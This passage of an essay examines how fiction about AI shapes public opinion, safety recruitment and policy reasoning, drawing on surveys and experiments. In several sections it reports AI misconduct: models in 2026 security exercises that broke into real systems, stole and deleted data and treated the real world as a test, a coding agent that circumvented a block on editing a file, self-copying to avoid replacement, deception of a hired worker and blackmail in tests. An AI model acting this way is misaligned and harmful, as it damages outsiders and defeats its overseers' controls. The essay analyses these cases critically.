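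Real laws have been much more modest than fictional ones. Since August 2026 the European Union has required companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human, and California has had a similar rule for companion chatbots since early 2026. Nautilus points out that the Bulgarian novelist Lyuben Dilov proposed a law in 1974 that a robot must always identify itself as a robot. Dilov's law binds the robot, as Asimov's laws do, but the real ones bind the companies. Someone who has learned about regulation from robot stories may therefore overlook the rules for companies.

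### Novelists who work on AI safety

Max Harms, an alignment researcher who blogs as Raelifin, has written several novels about AI. *Crystal Society* is narrated by one of several minds that share a robot but have different goals, and *Red Heart* (2025) is a thriller. In *Red Heart is Now Available*, Harms complains that almost no fiction is based on the AI that now exists, and that in most recent stories the AI is basically a weird human. He tried to put current alignment theory into *Red Heart*, including some of his own research.

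Several people who work on AI safety have told Harms that *Crystal Society* made them aware of the risks. This is some evidence that the novel can interest people in the subject, although such readers are the most likely to write to him. Harms himself came to the field through technical writing.

He also admits that novels can mislead. He once confidently told someone important at a party that Disney did not own Disney World, a false claim he had picked up from a science fiction novel. He advises other writers to draw attention to whatever they are unsure about, so that readers think about it for themselves before the plot settles it. This is a good idea, but nobody seems to have tested it, and in some of the memory experiments, drawing attention to an error made readers more likely to repeat it.

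Olsberg is a novelist who has published more than 50 books in German. His first, about an AI that gets out of control, was a bestseller in 2007, and he now says he had no idea then how that could really happen. He has since taken part in an AI safety training programme, and he considers *Virtua* probably his most realistic novel about AI.

Even so, readers of the book noticed that a character called Jerry talks to the AI before its public launch, when the company is supposed to be keeping it isolated. Olsberg admitted that he had not thought this through and promised to explain it in a revised version. The mistake affects what the book teaches, because much of the argument about containing a dangerous AI concerns what the AI is connected to. Another reader wondered why an AI with that much access did not copy itself onto the internet.

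Another complaint was that the most reasonable characters in *Virtua* say alignment is impossible. Olsberg replied that he had been pessimistic on purpose, and that he doubts anyone can prove that an uncontrollable AI is beneficial. He gives his own view in an epilogue. But readers will tend to believe what the wisest character in a novel says, and many researchers think alignment is very hard but possible. All these comments come from a forum where people already discuss AI risk. One commenter praised the number of references to safety concepts, which newcomers might enjoy less.

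### Scenarios published as forecasts

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, with characters and a plot. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the team that wrote it. In the story, a company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up research on better AI systems, then discovers that one of them, Agent-4, is misaligned. The story then splits into an ending in which people slow down and another in which they race ahead.

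The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a post about reactions to the scenario, reports that almost a million people visited the scenario's web page in the first few weeks. The team also gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. US Vice President JD Vance says he has read the scenario, according to 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*. As with Reagan and *The Day After*, this doesn't show what he learned from it. Harms has met many people without technical training who read the scenario to the end and would never have finished a technical paper half as long.

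The scenario's best explanation is of inner misalignment, the idea *AI Fables* wanted a story about. Agent-4's training mostly rewards it for succeeding at difficult tasks, so it comes to like succeeding and treats everything else as "an annoying constraint", like a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* includes the passage and compares Agent-4 to a real coding agent. The company Replit had told the agent not to edit a file, but it edited the file anyway. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change.

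The plot's single leading company is less convincing. Harms thought the authors were too quick to assume one leader instead of several companies racing each other. They replied that most industries have a leader, and that even a small lead would become a large one once AI systems were doing the research. By the start of 2026, however, a post from the project, quoted by Reletter, said that a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead. A single leader is easier to write about, and its board can decide to slow down, whereas with five competitors the calculation about skipping tests applies to all of them.

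Another critic, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 does nothing when people discover that it is misaligned and cut off the memory its copies share, since it is supposed to be extremely capable and would probably see this coming. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He had thought of it himself but didn't change the story because it could still make sense. For example, Agent-4 might be excellent at research but bad at company politics, or the committee might act before anyone told Agent-4. These explanations are possible, but the hopeful ending depends on one of them, and a reader could come away believing that a superhuman AI is fairly easy to catch.

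Kokotajlo's record lends the scenario some credibility. In 2021 he published a similar one about the years up to 2026, and *Introducing AI 2027* says the earlier scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". But getting the spread of chatbots roughly right does not show that he is right about Agent-4, and a plot this detailed is very unlikely to come true in full.

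*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mainly argues that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence. It also includes a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The publisher, Penguin, describes the story on its page for the book as "one possible extinction scenario". Such a story can show how a catastrophe might happen, but not how likely it is, since the writers decide whether each step succeeds.

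The film director Kathryn Bigelow was reading the book in October 2025, according to MIRI (2025), the research institute that Soares runs. The institute also published questions for reading groups and offered to help organise them (MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!*, 2025). Reading groups would be a good place to find out whether people can explain the argument after finishing the book.

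### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was published nine days after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access.

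| Model | What it did | What it said about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, then used a password leaked from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | It was simulated |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | It was part of a copy of the whole internet; the model stopped when it realised otherwise |
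| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied its users' data and deleted records | It was real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outsider's machine | It was part of the exercise |

A later assessment by Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between copies of the models. All three are main elements of stories about machine rebellion. The company blames "recklessness", meaning that the models were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task, and "biased reasoning", meaning they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

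The paper clip maximiser is a better guide to these incidents than a killer robot. The models kept pursuing the hidden text when the harm to outsiders should have stopped them. Mythos 5 also sought resources as a means to an end, as the theory predicts, but only as many as it needed. It needed an email address to upload its software, and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find some cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and stopped looking for money.

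The incidents do not support the idea that machines fight to stay switched on. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally broken its practice target, which made the exercise impossible, and that it tried to quit eight times. The software would not let it leave, so it looked for another way to finish. Like Speedy, it was stuck with an order it could not carry out, but it did much more damage.

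In fiction, a machine usually behaves well while people are testing it and turns on them once it reaches the real world. Mythos 5, by contrast, was already in the real world but kept saying that it was in a test. When researchers reran the model from points during the attack and made it clearer that the internet was real, it became more willing to admit that it might be hurting someone. But it usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of the company's monitoring systems would have missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

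This is the company's account of its own models, and the independent evaluator METR has begun its own investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which British government testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The company thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

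### Whose motives the stories describe

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that frightening stories about AI attribute human desires to machines that have none. One of her examples is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari likes to tell, in which GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a human through the website Taskrabbit and claimed to have poor eyesight. Harari leaves out that researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone, gave it an account and a false name, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track.

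Gefter's other main example is a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience that the chatbot really did not want to be shut down. But as she explains in the Nautilus reprint, the researchers had instructed it to pursue a goal at all costs, told it that nothing else mattered, and explained how to make the copy.

She is right that both stories are misleading without these details. She concludes, as quoted by Polvinen (2026), that today's AI systems "show no evidence of having developed their own goals or desires" and that the stories are marketing copy. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball similarly describes AI extinction as a story that the industry has imposed.

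Hinton replied to Gefter that a sufficiently intelligent system will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. This is the argument about the off switch, which does not require the system to have a desire to live. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Gefter that people don't behave this way. Someone asked to fetch a cup of coffee does not try to accumulate all the resources in the world or make sure nobody can stop her.

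Mitchell's example is a good one, but a person fetching coffee also knows, without being told, that she mustn't steal the money for it. Mythos 5 did try to use other people's payment credentials to get a phone number. The break-ins, which were disclosed after Gefter wrote in April 2026, weaken her case in one respect. Researchers had told the models to attack something, but nobody had told them to leave the exercise. So a model can do serious harm that nobody asked for without having any desires. The incidents are still no evidence that models want to survive, so her criticism stands on that point.

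The suspicion about marketing is reasonable, since a company may profit from making its product sound powerful. But a company also takes a legal risk by admitting that its models broke into other firms. A lawyer told SC Media that prosecutors may have to investigate if a victim files a criminal complaint.

Mitchell also cited the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks people who imagine an AI pursuing one goal regardless of the harm are really describing corporations. The comparison of Agent-4 to a chief executive suggests he has a point. But that doesn't make the stories wrong, because a company judged only on its profits and a model rewarded only for finishing tasks may cut corners for much the same reason.

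### Stories as training data

Models learn from text that includes a great deal of science fiction, so some people worry that stories about hostile AI teach models to be hostile. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic has blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" for blackmail in its tests. Tice and colleagues tested this by training small language models from scratch and asking them to choose between good and bad behaviour. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad behaviour 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained on text with most discussion of AI removed. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the figure from 45% to 51%, but only on questions that matched the documents, and the increase disappeared after later training. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it from 45% to 9%, and most of that improvement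 remained after later training.

These documents included news articles and research papers as well as fiction, and made up about 1% of the training text. That is roughly 5.5 billion word fragments, or as much text as 40,000 novels. A novelist writing about a dangerous AI therefore need not worry much about the effect of one more book. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument about *AI 2027*, and adds that companies could leave such stories out of the training data if they turned out to matter.

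## Whether fiction shapes public opinion about AI

Many people who work on AI believe that stories about hostile machines have misled the public. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI and other technologies, complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the group first talked about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She was referring to *The Terminator* (1984), in which a killer robot comes back from a future where the computer network Skynet is exterminating humanity.

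The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* warns that exaggerated fears and an obsession with humanlike robots may contribute to a misinformed debate about how to fund and regulate AI. It adds that controlling the stories people tell is neither achievable nor desirable. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, wondered whether anyone would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films.

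Scharre was asking a question and Javorsky was describing the pictures that editors choose, so neither statement is evidence of what the public believes. The meaning of "fearing the wrong thing" is also unclear. Some critics think people worry about a robot uprising when they should worry about their jobs. Many AI safety researchers, however, worry about losing control of AI systems and object that the films badly explain how it would happen, by showing machines that hate people and have metal skeletons. A survey that measures only support for AI can't test that objection.

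### What people think of first

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer, most often "robots" or "computers". About 13% mentioned some danger and 11% mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named the Terminator or Skynet, and 56 said that AI would take over or end the world.

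These figures probably understate the influence of films. Many people typed a single word, and some of the 554 who mentioned robots may have been picturing the Terminator. Still, if the Terminator dominated the public's idea of AI, more than one person in 50 should have mentioned it.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, gave people a list of answers instead, which makes recall easier. They surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 about films, television and video games. Asked which images of AI came to mind, 53% chose helpful robots and 43% chose killer robots. Asked what AI can do, 51% said it could replace human jobs, 44% said run surveillance on people, and only 19% said take over the world.

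They had also held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas, who watched clips from *Terminator 2* and other films. Only one participant called a doomsday scenario realistic. This person expected an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" to destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. The scenario is nothing like the film, but it is quite a good summary of the paper clip problem.

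A film may also make people take AI less seriously, though critics of the Terminator usually worry that it makes people too afraid. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports on focus groups about AI in medicine. One participant had first learned of AI from Schwarzenegger's films and had concluded that it belonged to "a fantasy world".

### Surveys of science fiction viewers

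In the March 2020 survey, the people who watched the most science fiction were the least hostile to AI. According to the University of Delaware, 67% of frequent viewers wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch science fiction. One would expect the opposite if science fiction made people hostile to AI.

Most of that gap probably reflects other differences between people who watch more science fiction and people who watch less. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for sex, age, education, politics, interest in technology news and several other factors. After that adjustment, each step up their four-step scale of science fiction viewing was associated with only 0.04 points more support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that was not statistically significant.

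A follow-up survey six months later covered 1,205 of the same people. This is a better test because it can show whether heavy viewers changed their minds more than others did, and they did not. Each step up in viewing in March predicted a change of 0.02 points by the autumn, with a standard error of 0.03, while each step up in following technology news predicted a rise of 0.10 points.

Six months in 2020 may be too late to detect the effect of older films, though. Someone who had feared AI since seeing *The Terminator* in 1984 would show no change in the survey. The question about viewing also grouped the hostile Skynet with the friendly robots of *Star Wars*, and their effects might cancel out.

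Brewer and colleagues did find that viewing mattered in combination with other habits. Let *s*, *n* and *t* stand for how often someone watches science fiction, follows technology news and talks about technology, each from 0 (hardly ever) to 3 (nearly every day). Their model predicts that support for AI in the autumn, compared with that of a similar person who does none of these things, will differ by

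0.02*s* − 0.01*n* − 0.04*t* + 0.06*sn* + 0.05*nt* − 0.09*st*.

| Habits followed nearly every day | Predicted difference in support for AI (points on a 0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Science fiction only | +0.06 |
| Science fiction and technology news | +0.57 |
| Science fiction and talking about technology | −0.87 |
| All three | +0.09 |

The researchers suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable, reassured science fiction fans that the frightening stories were far-fetched, while in conversation people dwelt on those stories. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers had predicted only the first result. The combinations together explained less than 1% of the variation in support. Many fans surely both follow the news and talk about it, and their support ends up almost the same as if they had none of the three habits.

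Nader and colleagues found that people who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. They were somewhat more likely to believe that it could replace jobs or run surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news.

What mattered more was whether people thought that entertainment depicts AI realistically.

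| Belief about AI | Think entertainment is realistic | Think it is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| It could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| Optimistic about its future (leaving out the undecided) | 83% | 64% |

The gap in the top row is small, and with samples this size, chance alone would produce one as large about one time in five. The published test gave a much clearer result, presumably because it also covered the half of respondents who had no firm view on realism. The next two rows are the best survey evidence for the critics, since people who found on-screen AI realistic thought less about jobs and surveillance. But these people were also more optimistic about AI, and more of them could imagine feeling affection for one, so they seem to be enthusiasts rather than people scared by films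 like The Terminator.

Results are similar for technologies that don't exist yet. In February 2024, communication researchers asked 1,015 Americans about uploading human minds to computers and about terraforming (making other planets habitable). On a scale from 0 to 4, each additional step of science fiction viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming. Yet several episodes of the television series *Black Mirror* show people imprisoning or torturing uploaded minds. The researchers think even a frightening story can make a technology seem possible and exciting.

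They also report that absorption in science fiction accounts for part of the pattern. This is weak evidence, because everyone who hardly ever watched the genre automatically scored zero for absorption, so the absorption score partly measures how much people watched.

All these correlations could run in either direction, because people choose what they watch. People who love gadgets probably watch more science fiction, while someone who distrusts machines might avoid *The Terminator*, or might enjoy it because it confirms his views. Adjusting for education or politics removes only the differences that researchers have measured. Adjusting can also hide part of a film's effect. If a film gets a child interested in technology, and this interest leads her to follow technology news, then adjusting for how much news she follows removes some of the film's influence from the estimate.

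### Experiments with killer robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, ran one of the few experiments on whether fiction shapes public opinion about AI. Their 2018 study, which they describe in an article for Good Authority, was about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and defenders of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten people.

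Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits that included several with killer robots. Half answered this before giving their opinions of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots".

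How much people disliked the weapons did not differ significantly overall with what the researchers called them or whether people had just been thinking about films. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical objections to letting a machine decide whom to kill.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction films were more opposed to the weapons. Answering the questions about films first strengthened that opposition, but only among the most devoted fans.

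The opposition of fans in general is another correlation. The result for question order is more interesting because the order was assigned at random. It suggests that fans do draw on the films when they think about weapons, at least after being reminded of them. But fans were a small part of the sample. If they made up a tenth of it, about 50 of them answered in each order, and an experiment with groups of that size would miss a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time. When a comparison this small does reach statistical significance, it tends to exaggerate the effect.

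Young and Carpenter's experiment shows that campaigners can't easily frighten the public by mentioning killer robots. It doesn't prove their conclusion that killer robot fiction has no significant effect on most people, because it tested the effect of a label and a reminder, not of films that people had already seen.

Carpenter had reached the same conclusion in earlier research, where the label changed neither people's fear of the weapons nor their support for a ban. She did think the label affected how the press covered the campaign. This could explain why Javorsky saw so many pictures of the Terminator, since a picture of a robot skeleton may help get an article published whether or not it changes what readers think.

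In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested such pictures in an experiment on the same 1,936 people, as part of the March 2020 survey. Some saw a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film. Others saw virtual assistants, friendly real robots or no picture. Separately, the researchers showed people a sentence about the benefits of AI, a sentence warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", both sentences or neither.

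The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they made some difference in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest (2.70) among people who saw Alexa and Siri with the sentence about benefits. This gap is weak evidence about the pictures because it compares the two extremes of 16 groups of about 120 people each, and those groups differed in text as well as pictures. A picture of the Terminator may make a frightening article a little more frightening, but it seems to do little above a neutral one.

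### Experiments with AI stories

In both experiments, people only read a phrase or looked at a picture. Experiments that use whole stories about robots are rarer, and they do not support the complaint about the Terminator.

In Mara and Appel's *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), 75 people met Telenoid, a remote-controlled robot that looks partly human. Some had first read a short story about the robot, some a leaflet with facts, and the rest nothing. According to the blog OnFiction (2015), readers of the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than the other two groups did. With only about 25 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the comparison with the leaflet suggests that the story had an effect that information alone did not.

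In a later experiment, people watched either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or an unrelated film. The researchers report that those who saw the robot film understood humanoids more clearly afterwards, and that this was indirectly linked to more willingness to accept such robots. Films with sympathetic robots can therefore make people more comfortable with robots, though murderous ones might have the opposite effect.

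Researchers have measured support, eeriness and willingness to use a robot, but no published experiment seems to have asked people to explain an alignment problem after they read or watched a story about AI. People can be comfortable with a robot without knowing how it might go wrong, so these studies don't provide the evidence on public understanding that AI safety campaigners most need.

A simple experiment could test this. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three texts: a factual page about badly specified goals, a story about a robot that hates its makers, or "Runaround". They could then ask the readers what might go wrong in a new case, such as a hospital that rewards its scheduling software for shortening the waiting list. Readers who understood the problem should see that the software could shorten the list by refusing to add patients, while those who learned only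 that robots are dangerous might say that it will turn against the doctors.

### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence could distract the public from more pressing issues. This is a more precise version of the complaint that fiction makes people fear the wrong thing. Researchers can test it by showing people warnings of catastrophe and measuring whether they worry less about other issues.

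*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The experiments used news, not fiction. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

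On a scale from 1 to 5, the catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, although the second increase could be due to chance. People thought the immediate harms were more likely than the catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

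One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. This difference just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which was not significant either. The three experiments had 69 registered hypotheses, so a few chance results are to be expected.

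These experiments are good evidence that a warning about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about biased software. They are weaker evidence about politics, because a respondent can rate every danger as serious, but a parliamentary committee that spends months on superintelligence has less time for facial recognition. The experiments also measured answers right after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of such coverage.

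The results for headlines also can't settle whether fiction crowds out other worries about AI. Headlines have no characters and take a minute to read. A two-hour film in which the hero's only problem is a murderous machine might crowd out other worries more effectively, or it might just add one, as the headlines did. The fact that fiction's events are invented probably matters less, because calling a text fiction seems to have little effect on how much it persuades people.

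### Reviews of the research

Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from this literature. One systematic review finds that negative portrayals in science fiction significantly increase fear of AI and hinder its adoption, particularly among younger people. That conclusion is much firmer than the evidence described above supports, because the largest surveys found no overall link between science fiction and fear of AI or opposition to it, and the experiments with pictures and labels found no overall effect.

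*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of English-language theory and experiments published up to 2025, is more careful. It concludes that the effect of science fiction is complex and depends heavily on context. This fits the evidence better, but any review would reach the same conclusion if many of the results were noise. The review does not pool the studies statistically, so it can't estimate the average effect. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024) gives perhaps the fairest summary, which is that researchers know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence what different publics think.

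Young and Carpenter, Nader and colleagues, and Brewer and colleagues all collected their data before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. People who had never talked to a chatbot had little besides films and news to base their opinions on. Fiction may have less influence now that people can compare a story with a chatbot on their phones, although this wouldn't help them much in judging a story about losing control of AI.

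Researchers have recently proposed that science fiction limits what people can imagine instead of changing how they feel. They report that people find it easier to describe a terrible future with AI in detail than a good one, and suggest that films have supplied the details. This would explain how films could matter without making viewers more hostile. But disasters may be easier to describe even without films, just as most people could say more about a bad holiday than a good one. Researchers could test the idea by comparing people who have seen many dystopian films with people who have seen few, or by giving some people a detailed utopian story before asking them to describe a future with AI.

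### Fiction as a recruiter

A story that fails to move public opinion may still matter a great deal to a few readers. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a long fan fiction that Eliezer Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015, in which Harry investigates magic by running experiments. The book has very little to do with AI, but readers who liked it could go on to LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky had founded, where he had written hundreds of essays on reasoning and the dangers of AI.

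Many people who work on AI safety say that this is how they found the field, and some say the same of Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society*. Their testimony is more credible than most claims about the influence of fiction, because people usually know how they first heard of an unusual profession, just as Alex Luebke knows where he read about pumping water from under glaciers.

She is less reliable on whether she would have come without the novel. Someone who enjoys hundreds of thousands of words about a boy testing hypotheses is the sort of person who might have found LessWrong through a friend. Surveys of LessWrong users in the early 2010s asked how they had discovered the forum, and a substantial minority named the novel. The surveys count people who stayed on the forum, most of whom never worked on AI safety, and leave out readers who went no further than the book.

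Even a modest effect could be important, because the field is small. Suppose that 100 of 500 researchers first heard of AI safety through a novel, and that 70 of them would have found it some other way. The novel has then added 30 people, which would be invisible in an opinion poll but is 6% of the field. (These figures are invented.)

Supporters have tried to recruit people in this way. In 2019 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks such as those from AI, recommended spending $28,000 to give copies of Yudkowsky's novel to winners of mathematics olympiads. The organisers could have tested the book's effect by offering it to a randomly chosen half of the winners and comparing how many in each half worked on AI safety 10 years later.

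The novel attracts readers, while the essays do the explaining. That is a good use of fiction, but it requires readers who are willing to go on to the essays. It also affects who enters the field, because a profession that recruits through one novel will get many people who share the tastes, and perhaps the blind spots, reflected in it.

### Readers who run technology companies

A few readers of science fiction are powerful enough to act on it themselves. In a 2021 essay for the *New York Times*, the historian Jill Lepore argued that technology billionaires, Elon Musk above all, have misread the books they say inspired them. Musk helped found OpenAI and later started a rival AI company. He often praises Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comedy in which one planet grows rich by building luxury worlds for customers too wealthy to be satisfied with existing ones. Lepore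 reads the book as a satire on people like Musk.

She makes the same point about Iain M. Banks, a socialist whose Culture novels describe a civilisation without money or billionaires, run largely by benevolent superintelligent machines. Musk has named SpaceX's landing platforms after Banks's starships.

Naming a ship after one of Banks's spacecraft doesn't show that Musk misread the novels, since a reader can enjoy the spacecraft and ignore the economics. Lepore has a stronger case that he misread them where he makes a claim about their politics. In 2018 Musk described himself as a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks wrote about. But he owns several large companies, and anarchists who do so are hard to find in the Culture novels. A reader who thinks otherwise has missed something Banks made fairly plain.

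It is much harder to show that Musk's reading of Banks, right or wrong, changed what he did. He may have wanted to build rockets for other reasons and found novels that fit, just as Tom Clancy's admirers in Washington may have found novels that fit views they already held. Dated memos document what followed Reagan's question about *WarGames*, but no comparable record connects Banks's novels to a decision at one of Musk's companies.

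Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave critics another example in May 2024, when he posted the word "her" on the day the company demonstrated a talking assistant. In Spike Jonze's film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with his operating system, which turns out to be in love with 641 other people and then leaves. Altman may have meant only that the assistant could converse as fluently as the one in the film, in which case he understood the film well enough and was using the part that suited his product.

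## What stories leave out of policy questions

Someone who remembers every scene of a climate novel may still be unable to choose between two climate policies. Philosophers, psychologists and at least one novelist have given reasons to think this would be true however good the novel was. Put together, the reasons make an argument:

1. Which policy is better usually depends on quantities, probabilities and trade-offs among many people.
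2. A story follows particular people through one sequence of events.
3. Readers can't tell which parts of a story the author researched and which she invented.
4. So a story can't, by itself, justify a belief about which policy is better.

The conclusion is about what readers have good reason to believe, which can differ from what a story persuades them to believe. One story can persuade people to favour a carbon tax and another can persuade them to scrap it, even if neither gives them a good reason.

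### When the answer depends on numbers

Suppose a river town is deciding whether to build a flood wall that would cost $2 million a year. The wall would prevent $100 million of damage in a bad flood. If the chance of such a flood is 5% a year, the wall saves $5 million a year on average and is worth building. If the chance is 1%, it saves $1 million a year on average, which is less than it costs. A novelist could write the same book in either case, so readers couldn't judge from the book alone whether the wall is worth building.

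Other policy questions depend less on figures. Dahlstrom and Ho (2012), in *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science*, borrow a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke between situations where everyone shares a goal and needs only to know how to reach it, such as escaping a tornado, and disputes over values that science can't settle, such as the one about abortion.

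Climate policy and AI policy raise both factual and moral questions. Physicists can work out how much sulphur in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but not whether one country should be allowed to cool it without asking the others. A story can help with the second question by showing who would have to live with the decision. Numbers matter to moral questions too, because few people would hold to a principle whatever the consequences. Policy choices therefore usually depend on quantities, though rarely on quantities alone.

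### More narrators

Dahlstrom and Ho suggest using several narrators when a writer wants readers to understand a dispute rather than take a side. A novel about the town with the carbon tax, for example, could have one narrator who gains from the tax and one who loses. Readers would learn that not everybody profits from the cheques, but they wouldn't learn how many people gain or lose.

| | Households that gain | Households that lose |
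|---|---|---|
| First town | 700, each emitting 9 tonnes and gaining $150 | 300, each emitting 19 tonnes and losing $350 |
| Second town | 300, each emitting 5 tonnes and gaining $350 | 700, each emitting 15 tonnes and losing $150 |

Suppose average emissions are 12 tonnes per person in each of two towns, and a carbon tax returns its revenue to residents in equal cheques. The tax rate and the cheque are the same in both towns. Most people in the first town emit less than the average and gain, while most in the second emit more and lose. A novel with two narrators, one who gains and one who loses, could be about either town, so readers couldn't learn from it whether most people gain.

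Even a novel with many narrators can mislead readers about how common an outcome is. If a policy ruins one household in 20, ten households chosen at random will include none of the ruined ones about 60% of the time. If the novelist deliberately includes one ruined household among the ten, readers may think that ruin is twice as common as it is.

Some novels leave their characters for whole chapters. In *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), John Steinbeck alternates the story of one farming family with general chapters about what was happening to thousands like them. In one of these, a tenant threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver says that he has his orders from the bank, and that the bank has its orders from the East, and the tenant can't find out whom to shoot. The scene explains well how an economic system can ruin people without a villain. Kim Stanley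 Robinson goes further in *The Ministry for the Future*, where one chapter explains the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

Some novels do more than follow particular people, since an author can put anything in a chapter, including a table of data. But a chapter on the Gini coefficient informs readers in the same way an essay does. The story around it gets them to read the chapter and perhaps makes them care about the answer to the policy question.

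A story can follow more than one sequence of events. Paul Auster's novel *4 3 2 1* (2017) gives four versions of the same boy's life, and *AI 2027* has two endings. Neither format shows how likely each version is.

### Ten likely steps

Suppose a thriller describes how an AI system escapes from the company that built it. The plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole plot is

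0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or about 11%. For the plot to be more likely than not, each step would need a chance of more than 93%.

Readers may well find a plot more believable with each added step, because each step helps to explain the next. In experiments published in 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found this pattern in judgements of probability. They asked 245 Canadian students about events that might happen the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1%. But a flood caused by a Californian earthquake can't be more likely than a flood from any cause, because the second includes the first.

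People who forecast for a living did no better in a similar experiment at a 1982 conference in Istanbul, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

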